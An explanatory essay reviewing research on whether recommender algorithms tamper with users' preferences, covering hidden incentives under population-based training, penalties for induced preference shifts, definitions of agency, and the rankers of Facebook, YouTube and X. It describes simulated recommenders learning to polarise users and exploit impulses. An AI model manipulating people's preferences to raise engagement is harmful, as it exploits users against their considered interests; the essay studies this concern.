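An algorithm that looks further ahead can gain more from tampering with its users, but tampering also becomes harder to learn. With 300 posts instead of 30, the break-even multiplier in the example falls to about 1.0025, if the change in the user lasts that long. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a simple class of problems, in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, then the best policy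 will always cause the change when the horizon is long enough.

Yet long-term signals are poor. Wang and colleagues, the Pinterest team that looked for early signs of regular use, describe data on whether users return as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Given one occasional user who was about to become a regular and one who wasn't, their model would rank the first as more likely to do so 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect of a single post on a user's politics must be much harder to detect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live recommender from 2019 that counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, which is probably too short for most changes in a user's politics.

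The objection is therefore strongest against Russell's claim that feeds were already reshaping their users' politics in 2019. It is a weak argument that feeds never could, because it depends on effects being small and learning methods being poor, and learning methods improve.

### Does a short horizon prevent it?

If tampering is rewarded only later, a company might hope to prevent it by making the system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. In a feed, it can happen because different people start using the service or the same people's tastes change. It isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that works will reduce the number of collisions in its own data.

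Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn the behaviour, and revealed if the system could learn it. A recommender might have a strong incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, but the incentive stays hidden if training compares only the results of one recommendation at a time.

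Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which the system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A system with γ set at zero should never cooperate, because the benefit comes too late to count. With ordinary training methods, the systems nearly always behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the myopic systems often learned to cooperate. Each copy was still learning from immediate reward, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

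Even plain Q-learning with γ at zero failed the test in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A system that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so it receives the delayed point for the earlier move just as it cooperates again, and the learning method wrongly credits the new move.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return, while others became less likely to. Users would therefore change under any training method, so the researchers tested whether population-based training would change them more. With it, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests moved faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra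 shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than the ordinary method. In this simulation, only the more capable systems exploited the incentive, as one would expect from Russell's argument.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by context swapping, which moves each copy of the system to a different environment at every step, so that another copy benefits from any investment. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. Their results suggest that setting γ to zero may not be enough to remove the incentive in a company's system. A company that repeatedly tests versions of its feed and keeps whichever has the best figures after a month is also selecting over a longer period than any one version was trained for.

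A myopic system can also change its users without any hidden planning. In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A user's tastes are an arrow p and a post is an arrow q, both of length 1. The user's liking for the post, from −1 to 1, is the product p·q, which is higher the more closely the arrows line up. After each post, the user's tastes move to

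p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η (eta) sets how easily the user changes. Suppose a user starts with a mild liking of 0.2 for some kind of post and η is 0.1. If the system shows the same post 30 times, the liking climbs to about 0.96. Nearly any post that the user slightly likes would do as well, so Dean and Morgenstern call maximising engagement in this model almost trivial. The system needs no plan and no model of the user's psychology. It just has to repeat itself, and the user comes round.

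Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that real users get bored, which their model leaves out. Much also depends on the psychology a model assumes. Their system would change people by showing them what they like, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's would do so by showing them posts from the other side. If opposing posts only annoyed people, or occasionally persuaded them, the three-phase strategy would fail.

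Shortening the horizon can even make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases clicks today but gradually destroys users' trust. A myopic system will always choose clickbait, while one that has a longer horizon will avoid it because of the later losses. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Which changes are acceptable?

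Another approach is to measure how a recommender changes people and penalise the changes that seem wrong. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose doing this before the system goes live. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.

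They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. One crude option is to count only the preferences users started with, which makes any change suspect. The other is to use the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items. Carroll and colleagues call these changes natural preference shifts, a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. A recommender does well if users would also have enjoyed its choices with their initial preferences, or with those they would have developed naturally.

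The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and everyone began near 130 degrees. Users behaved less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, which made them easier to satisfy there. This builds in Russell's idea that predictable users are more profitable. The researchers trained three recommenders. The first was trained to maximise immediate engagement, the second to maximise long-term engagement with reinforcement learning, and the third with reinforcement learning and a penalty for straying from the safe shifts.

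| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Its choices had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The myopic system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalised system kept much closer to the safe shifts, even when the researchers trained it only against their learned model of users, as a real company would have to.

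The penalised system's high total is unsurprising, since its training maximised that total. Its engagement is more informative, at about 30% lower than the unpenalised system's and lower even than the myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but platforms celebrate increases in watch time of a fraction of 1%. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that real settings may differ. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

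In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) consider penalising the wrong kind of change promising, but object to using random recommendations as the standard for what is natural. Their larger objection is that the method ignores what users think of the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. A recommender that brought this about would be helpful, even though it caused a large shift. Somebody else may enjoy a certain kind of film and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin call these preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, and argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without them.

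They suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation is likely to affect them and ask for their consent, a bit like a film classification. It could also tell them what it has inferred about their tastes and let them object. But they note that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences instead, and they don't know how easy that would be.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid judging people's preferences. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are their example. Training calculates rewards as though the user's beliefs had developed as they would have under some default recommendation. The reward therefore doesn't depend on how the actual recommendations change the user's opinions, and the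 system gains nothing by changing them.

The algorithm may still change minds by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare the cases their method suits to a puzzle box, which opens easily if one presses the right spots but withstands careless handling. The method is safe only if people's beliefs are similarly robust. They suggest that political beliefs may be, since most people hear influences from many directions and can think critically. The users in Dean and Morgenstern's model are not robust at all, because repeatedly showing them any post they mildly like shifts their preferences towards it. Their remedy is to choose a mixture of posts whose effects roughly cancel out, which is possible if the supply of content is varied enough.

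In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers at Meta, judge the content instead. They look for recommendations that balance clicks against the user's growing tendency to consume harmful material, and their methods beat simpler ones in a simulation that started from real film data. Someone still has to decide what is harmful, but that may be easier than deciding what other people ought to like.

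Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that no simple rule will settle which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time will convert him. A system that serves Bob's initial preferences will protect him from this, but if he had begun as a believer, it would keep him one and undo any change of heart. Serving only his final preferences gives the system an incentive to make him easy to please.

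They compare eight such rules, and each one either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this rule requires the system to do nothing. They are less pessimistic than these results suggest, since people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

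### What has happened on real platforms?

The simulations leave open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems act on the incentive to do so. Carroll (2023) raised both questions in a talk at Cambridge, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*. Researchers still study them mainly through simulation. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulation as the primary method for studying long-term feedback when live experiments are infeasible, and uses language models with invented personalities and memories as the users. These simulated users are more detailed than five sets of click probabilities, but a language model's tastes may not change the way a person's do.

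The closest recent evidence from a live service is an experiment that backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. For randomly chosen users, the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and they continued to use the app more for several weeks after the boost ended.

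Luo and colleagues explain this by saying that the campaign revealed tastes people already had. The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and got little data to correct its estimates. The campaign forced it to show them these videos. People watched, the system updated its estimates, and it kept showing them related videos after the campaign ended.

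A brief change in what people saw thus had a lasting effect on both the feed and their behaviour, which is the kind of feedback loop that the models assume. The explanation doesn't require tastes to have changed, but a few weeks of celebrity videos might also have created a liking for them. Increased use alone is consistent with both possibilities. Luo and colleagues favour discovery, partly because of which videos the feed went on to show and how the effect varied with users' earlier exposure. Either way, the platform's staff had introduced the unusual videos, and the algorithm had not given up any clicks to change its users.

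A platform would need a different experiment to detect a recommender exploiting user tampering. It could randomly assign people to a myopic recommender or one with a long horizon, and survey both groups about their interests and opinions before and after. Tampering would be suggested if the long-horizon recommender got fewer clicks at first, changed its users' opinions more than the myopic one did, and later made up the lost clicks.

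## Do the algorithms that platforms use have agency?

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions for their effects. A recommender that gave up clicks today to change its users so that they click more next month would seem to have some agency. Accounts of agency differ on what else it requires, so people who agree on how a recommender works can still disagree about whether research on goal-seeking machines applies to it.

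### Planning, or repeating what worked?

Shah expected little spillover from work on recommender systems, partly because these systems don't make deliberate plans in new situations. Shah considers such planning, by a system that "deliberately and intentionally does things", the core feature of AI alignment.

Vendrov thought this was the crux. Vendrov was unsure exactly what Shah meant by "deliberately", but replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share of all recommenders, can produce and carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Vendrov added that they constantly encounter new situations because the world keeps changing, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers usually study.

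Shah asked how Vendrov knew. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning seemed to Shah to repeat what had worked well in the past. Shah thought the only likely exceptions were the largest ones, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and the systems that learned the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

Suppose a feed shows a new user a cookery video, then a comedy clip, then a long documentary. It may be repeating an order that worked before, because thousands of similar users stayed for the documentary, or it may be planning, by predicting how the user would react at each step of an order it had never tried, and the user can't tell which. Some cases fall in between. For example, a neural network that has learned this pattern from cookery videos may apply it to woodworking videos it has never shown before.

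The distinction matters for safety because a system that repeats what worked must first try a harmful tactic by chance, probably many times, and leave those attempts in the company's records, while a system that plans could succeed with the tactic the first time. But user tampering doesn't require planning in Shah's sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned by trial and error to polarise users, then polarised users it had not trained on. Shah's objection is therefore a stronger argument against comparing feeds to a machine that outwits its makers than against the worry that feeds change people.

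### What counts as an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as the view that something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. This standard is easy to meet. A user who thinks "it wants me to click" can predict a feed fairly well without knowing any of its weights, so both a myopic ranker and one with a long planning horizon count as agents. The description is less useful to an engineer, who can compute the scores. It also doesn't establish whether the feed would select content in order to change the user.

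Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. They wanted a test that would exclude lucky accidents, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

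(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. It passes the test because it responded to a change in what its actions achieve.

A thermostat is harder to classify. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. It doesn't adapt to the change, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction in reinforcement learning between the training process, which adapts to what actions achieve, and the finished policy, which generally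 doesn't because it is no longer being updated.

If angry posts suddenly began to bore a feed's users, a frozen ranker would keep recommending them, while one that the company retrains every day would soon stop. Even a myopic ranker is therefore part of an agent if we include the retraining, though that agent aims only at immediate reactions.

Suppose instead that angry posts get the same reactions as before but no longer give people a taste for more of them. Training with a long horizon would respond to this change, because the change affects the later reward from showing an angry post today. Ideal myopic training would adjust to users' new tastes only once they appeared in the data, and it would not choose posts in order to produce those tastes.

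Kenton and colleagues used their method to find a possible flaw in one proposed remedy for user tampering, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. A causal diagram of this design appears to show that the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But companies commonly build such models from past clicks. Suppose the records show that mild partisans who saw a run of angry posts went on to click on many more. The model will then predict many clicks from showing angry posts to mild partisans, and the recommender will show them those posts. If people had reacted differently, the model and the recommender would have been different too, so by this definition the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. A model built another way might avoid the problem, but the original diagram would be the same for both models.

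*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the definition depends on how a researcher draws the system. The method treats the rules that connect events, such as the rule for where the cheese appears, as separate "mechanisms". A researcher can draw the same situation with or without these mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. The paper also calls the method theoretical, with no practical way to apply it. A platform can't change how posts affect people's opinions just to see whether its ranker adapts, although it could try this on simulated users.

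Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no answer. They list four features that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system affects the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system acts as if someone designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
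- **Long-term planning:** the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

A system that needs only a topic to find the relevant papers for a literature review has more agency than a search engine, which leaves a student to choose and read the papers. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agents.

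A myopic ranker has the first three features to some degree. Engineers don't specify which posts suit which user, nobody approves each feed, and the ranker acts as if its purpose were to maximise the weighted score. But its freedom is narrow because it can only put posts in order. A ranker with a long horizon also has the fourth feature. Chan and colleagues reject the claim that AI agency is a myth, but they insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility onto it.

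| Test | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Passes, as a seeker of the next reaction | Passes, as a seeker of later engagement |
| Kenton and colleagues, with the model frozen | Fails | Fails |
| Kenton and colleagues, with retraining included | Passes for immediate reactions | Passes for later reactions too |
| Chan and colleagues' four features | Has three | Has all four |
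| Shah's standard, plans in new situations | Fails | Not shown |

Shah's standard is closer to a demanding definition by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Kenton and colleagues mention. Ngo's criteria for a goal-directed system include self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility. A feed algorithm could fall far short of these criteria and still learn to change its users, so it is more useful to look at the planning horizon in real systems.

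### What Facebook and YouTube tried

One commenter told Shah that social media companies have an obvious incentive to invest billions in reinforcement learning that keeps people on their platforms. Shah thought this was a reason to investigate, but not a reason to conclude that there was a real problem. Companies have published some evidence about what they built.

By 2018, Facebook had a long-horizon system making decisions about real users. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to decide which push notifications to send. The previous system predicted the chance of a click and of a "meaningful interaction" and combined the predictions into a score, much as a feed does. That earlier system missed effects that appeared long after the decision, or that nobody could trace to a single notification.

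The new system considers a person's possible notifications one after another, and either sends or drops each one. It earns reward when the person is active on Facebook and pays a penalty for each notification it sends. For each action, it estimates the total future reward, which the researchers call Q. It then compares the two estimates:

send if sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If Q is 5.2 for sending a notification and 5.0 for dropping it, the difference is 0.2, and the sigmoid of 0.2 is about 0.55. Facebook sends the notification if the threshold is 0.5. Someone who was about to open Facebook anyway will have a high Q for both actions, so the difference will be small. A system that only predicts clicks might notify that person at once.

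In a live test, the new system at first performed as well as the old one, then outperformed it as Facebook retrained it daily on the results of the system's own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, and Facebook replaced the old system for certain types of notification. A related system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity.

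Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. One check looks for a feature of the user's state that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. These are close to the two conditions that Everitt and colleagues set for an instrumental goal. The check means that engineers were looking for problems in which changing the user's state increases reward. Passing it does not prove manipulation, however, since the feature might just be how many notifications the person has had today.

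*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls Horizon the clearest public account of what a reinforcement learning system needs to run on a live product. Horizon is weaker evidence about feeds, because its notification system had two actions and a controller adjusted the threshold to keep the system's behaviour in line with the old one's. Facebook also used Horizon to save bandwidth on 360-degree videos, so reinforcement learning needn't be used to influence anyone.

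YouTube's experiment came closer to the case that worries safety researchers. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) reports that YouTube's existing ranker was myopic and scored videos by their expected immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that score with an estimate of long-term engagement and tested the change on a small fraction of users for three weeks. These users' sessions had more engagement time than those of the control group.

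The new ranker counted engagement on later visits to the homepage, up to a limit of N days, a number the researchers don't give. It discounted later engagement by the time that had passed. A visit after a gap of t got a weight of

γ^(t/c)

where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, engagement three days later would count for 73% of its value, and engagement two weeks later for 23%.

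Ie and colleagues gave the new ranker the same inputs and network structure as the myopic one, but changed what it learned to predict. The two systems would therefore look very similar to someone who examined how they were built, although only one took future visits into account. The long-term ranker multiplied each video's chance of a click by its estimated long-term value and sorted the results, without simulating possible futures. The estimates were based on what had happened after similar recommendations in the past, which is closer to Shah's description of repeating what worked than to Vendrov's description.

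Chan and colleagues list Meta, YouTube and Spotify among the companies that had deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in live products by 2023. Such systems sometimes choose posts only indirectly. *UnifiedRL* (2024) describes a large video recommender in which the learned action determines how the system computes each candidate's final score. The reward weights likes, shares and other behaviour according to how each correlates with the time people spend.

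Engineers also have reasons to keep these systems close to familiar behaviour. The *UnifiedRL* team found that the unusual actions a system needs to try to learn could drive users away. Ben Ayed and colleagues started from the existing production model partly to keep the new policy near behaviour the company already trusted.

Long sequences are also mathematically difficult to learn from old records. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* weights each recorded session by how much more likely the new system would be than the old one to make the same choices. The weight is found by multiplying the ratios for the individual choices. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2¹⁰, and that session counts as much as 1,024 sessions with a weight of 1. The researchers therefore limit how many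 ratios they multiply, which makes learning more stable but corrects less fully for the differences between the two systems.

### What X's code shows

The experiments at Facebook and YouTube are several years old and don't show what those companies' rankers do now. X has published much more recent code. In January 2026, Elon Musk, who owns the company, promised monthly releases, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Musk also said that AI alone had driven the feed since the previous November, as Social Media Today reported.

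X adapted the ranker's transformer from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. But in the version that X published in May 2026, the ranker only predicts reactions and doesn't write out a plan for the user. X describes separate software that sorts posts into categories and detects spam.

X also prevents the ranker from comparing candidates with one another. Each post's score depends on the user's history but not on the other posts in the batch, so X can store and reuse the score. This makes it hard for the ranker to arrange a sequence, such as several calm posts to prepare the user for an angry one. The published formula also has no term for whether the user comes back next week. It does reward the chance that a user will follow the author, which affects later feeds, but X's engineers chose to include that reaction. On this evidence, X's ranker is myopic, and Shah's description fits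 it well.

A language model could change this if a company gave it control of the whole feed. Chan and colleagues point out that such models can do planning tasks and that agency can emerge from general improvements even if the designers don't build it in. Such a recommender might meet Shah's standard without learning its tactics by trial and error on users.

Code also has limits as evidence. Wiedemann warns in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than one might assume, because a transformer now controls the selection. Earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, but a preference that the new model has learned from data would not be visible in the same way. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X released the core ranking code and its filters in August 2026, along with a tool that shows people how the ranking has treated their posts.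 The tool doesn't show how the feed has affected its readers.

The releases do show how often X changes its system. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested":

| Time in 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| December | −55.72 |

A like has a weight of 0.708, so the penalty now equals 78.7 likes. The first two increases were exactly 10% each, as if someone, or perhaps a tuning program, were raising the penalty in steps. Mick also found that X had added a score for whether people finish a video to the formula, with a weight of zero. In October, Musk announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

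### Is the testing process the real optimiser?

A platform's ranker is one part of a larger process. Engineers change a weight or a model and try the change in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They keep the version with the better results and train the next model on users' reactions to it. On one view, this whole loop is the optimiser, and it can plan further ahead than any of the models in it.

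Ie and colleagues describe part of the loop in terms of reinforcement learning. YouTube regularly trains a model, deploys it, and trains the next one on records of how users reacted. If the models predict long-term engagement, each new one estimates how well the previous feed did, and sorting videos by its predictions should produce a better feed. They call this a form of generalized policy iteration, a standard way to improve a policy by repeatedly evaluating it, in this case on real users, and acting on the result.

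An A/B test can extend a myopic model's horizon, although retraining the model doesn't. Suppose a company compares two myopic rankers that differ in one weight. With version A, people watch for 100 minutes every week. Version B gradually narrows their interests to subjects on which it predicts their reactions well, and they watch for 97, 100, 103 and 106 minutes in successive weeks. After one week, the company would choose A. After four weeks, it would choose B, because people have watched for a total of 406 minutes with B and 400 with A. Both rankers optimize only for the next reaction, and nobody at the company has to know why B did better. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations in which a program selected among copies of a myopic system.

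Whether this happens depends on how long the tests run and what they measure. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues at Google (2023) found that ordinary A/B tests often miss the long-term benefits of exploration, the kind of experimenting that bandit algorithms do. These tests often showed that exploration had no effect on engagement or even reduced it. The team designed new experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users to measure how exploration enlarged the range of videos in circulation and how that affected people's long-term experience.

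A test too short to detect a slow benefit will probably also miss any engagement gained by slowly changing people's tastes. Short tests therefore give some accidental protection against choosing algorithms that change users in this way. A company may lose that protection if it measures long-term results, even for a good reason such as finding out whether people tire of clickbait, since total engagement doesn't show whether people came back because the feed improved or because their tastes had narrowed.

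The loop also optimises slowly and clumsily, and it can only select from versions that somebody, or some tuning program, has proposed. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned opposite tactics for left-wing and right-wing users. A company would not find such a strategy by testing unless one of its versions already used it. A general tendency, such as slightly narrowing everyone's interests, would be much easier to select by accident.

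The loop is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. One of their examples is a firm that sets prices to maximise profit, and a platform would likewise choose a different feed if its tests came out differently. The loop even meets Shah's standard, because it contains engineers who make deliberate plans in new situations. But this is the ordinary agency of a company, and people do most of the planning. The engineers can also investigate why version B won and decide not to launch it, which neither ranker could do.

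## How far do feeds exploit the weaknesses of individual users?

A feed could do harm without any long-range planning by its software or the company that runs it. Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology, the American campaign group he co-founded, argue that people are watching for the moment when machines exceed human abilities and have missed an earlier one, when technology overwhelms human weaknesses. Software that could never outwit anyone may still choose videos well enough to keep a tired person up until two in the morning.

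The explanation from individual weakness requires only a myopic ranker, one that maximizes immediate clicks, and doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender gave up immediate clicks to make its users more partisan. A feed that exploits an existing weakness doesn't have to, because a user who gives in to an impulse clicks at once.

### One more post

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If it had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

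Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay, taking into account how much time it is likely to lose to the impulsive self later. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

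- v is the average value of a post to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the considered self is still interested.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which they call its moreishness.

The expected length of a visit, in posts, is

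1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the considered self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user sees while the considered self is interested. The second covers the scrolling after that interest ends. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't visit.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no moreishness, the user sees 10 posts on average, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total benefit of 5. If p rises to 0.8, impulse adds an average of 4 posts (0.8/0.2), each wasting time worth 1. The visit lengthens from 10 posts to 14, and the benefit falls from 5 to 1.

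Posts that leave users wanting more may also be better posts, as funny videos often are. To allow for this, the last column below adds 0.4 × p to v.

| Moreishness, p | Posts per visit | Benefit if quality stays the same | Benefit if quality rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | User stays away | User stays away |

A company that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two columns. Visits would also last 14 posts if the company left p at zero and made the posts interesting for longer, by raising q to about 0.93, but the user's benefit would then rise to 7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero, which in this example happens at 15 posts. With slightly more moreishness, the user quits "cold turkey".

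The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it assumes that people want whatever they do, so a change of ownership or business model would not be enough to fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in could learn only from behaviour. Planning further ahead might not help the platform either, since the user in the example keeps returning until the benefit runs out. Real users, though, differ in how much they value their time, so they would leave at different points and the company would get some warning.

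In the model, users correctly foresee how much time they will waste and stay away if a visit isn't worth it, so on average nobody loses by having the platform available. For a feed to leave people worse off than no feed, they would have to underestimate their own impulsiveness, which is plausible but is not part of the model. The model also leaves out addiction in the full sense, in which past use changes how much someone needs the product.

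### Why prediction might favour impulses

Kleinberg and colleagues don't explain why a platform would drift towards moreish posts rather than good ones. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Kristina Lerman of Indiana University proposes three mechanisms that would explain this.

The first mechanism concerns what software can observe. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn mainly about impulses. Information overload makes this worse, because it leads people to rely more on mental shortcuts. The second mechanism is a feedback loop in which a feed learns from behaviour it has already influenced, so small early differences can grow large. The third arises when millions of people are in such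 loops together, and it belongs with the effects of group behaviour.

Lerman's argument is close to Russell's but assumes less about what the algorithm does. In Russell's argument, the algorithm makes people more predictable, while in Lerman's it only selects the parts of their behaviour that are already predictable.

Eating disorders show how the first two mechanisms might combine. People pay attention to those with high status and copy them, which was a useful way to learn skills in small societies. On a feed, the same habit draws a teenager to pictures of idealised bodies. The pictures provoke envy and comparison, the teenager lingers on them, and the feed supplies more. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms' algorithms show more content about extreme dieting to users at risk of eating disorders. But she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media cause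 poor mental health, and her paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

The first mechanism is also less general than it sounds. Platforms record some fairly deliberate acts, such as following an account or saving a post, and Pinterest found that saves were a good early sign of regular use. How far a feed favours impulses should therefore depend on which reactions its engineers count and how much weight they give each one.

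### Do people want what the algorithm picks?

Evidence that angry posts get more engagement doesn't show that feeds exploit anyone's weaknesses. People might have chosen to follow angry accounts. They might also want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, but have no way to ask for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed a study to separate these possibilities, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

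In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Including the newest tweets controls for whom people follow, and the answers to the last question give a direct measure of their preferences.

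The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied. The algorithmic tweets scored 0.24 SD higher both for partisanship and for hostility towards the other political side. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would place the average algorithmic tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones. Anger in the tweets was higher by 0.47 SD, and by 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. After reading the political tweets the algorithm selected, people also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

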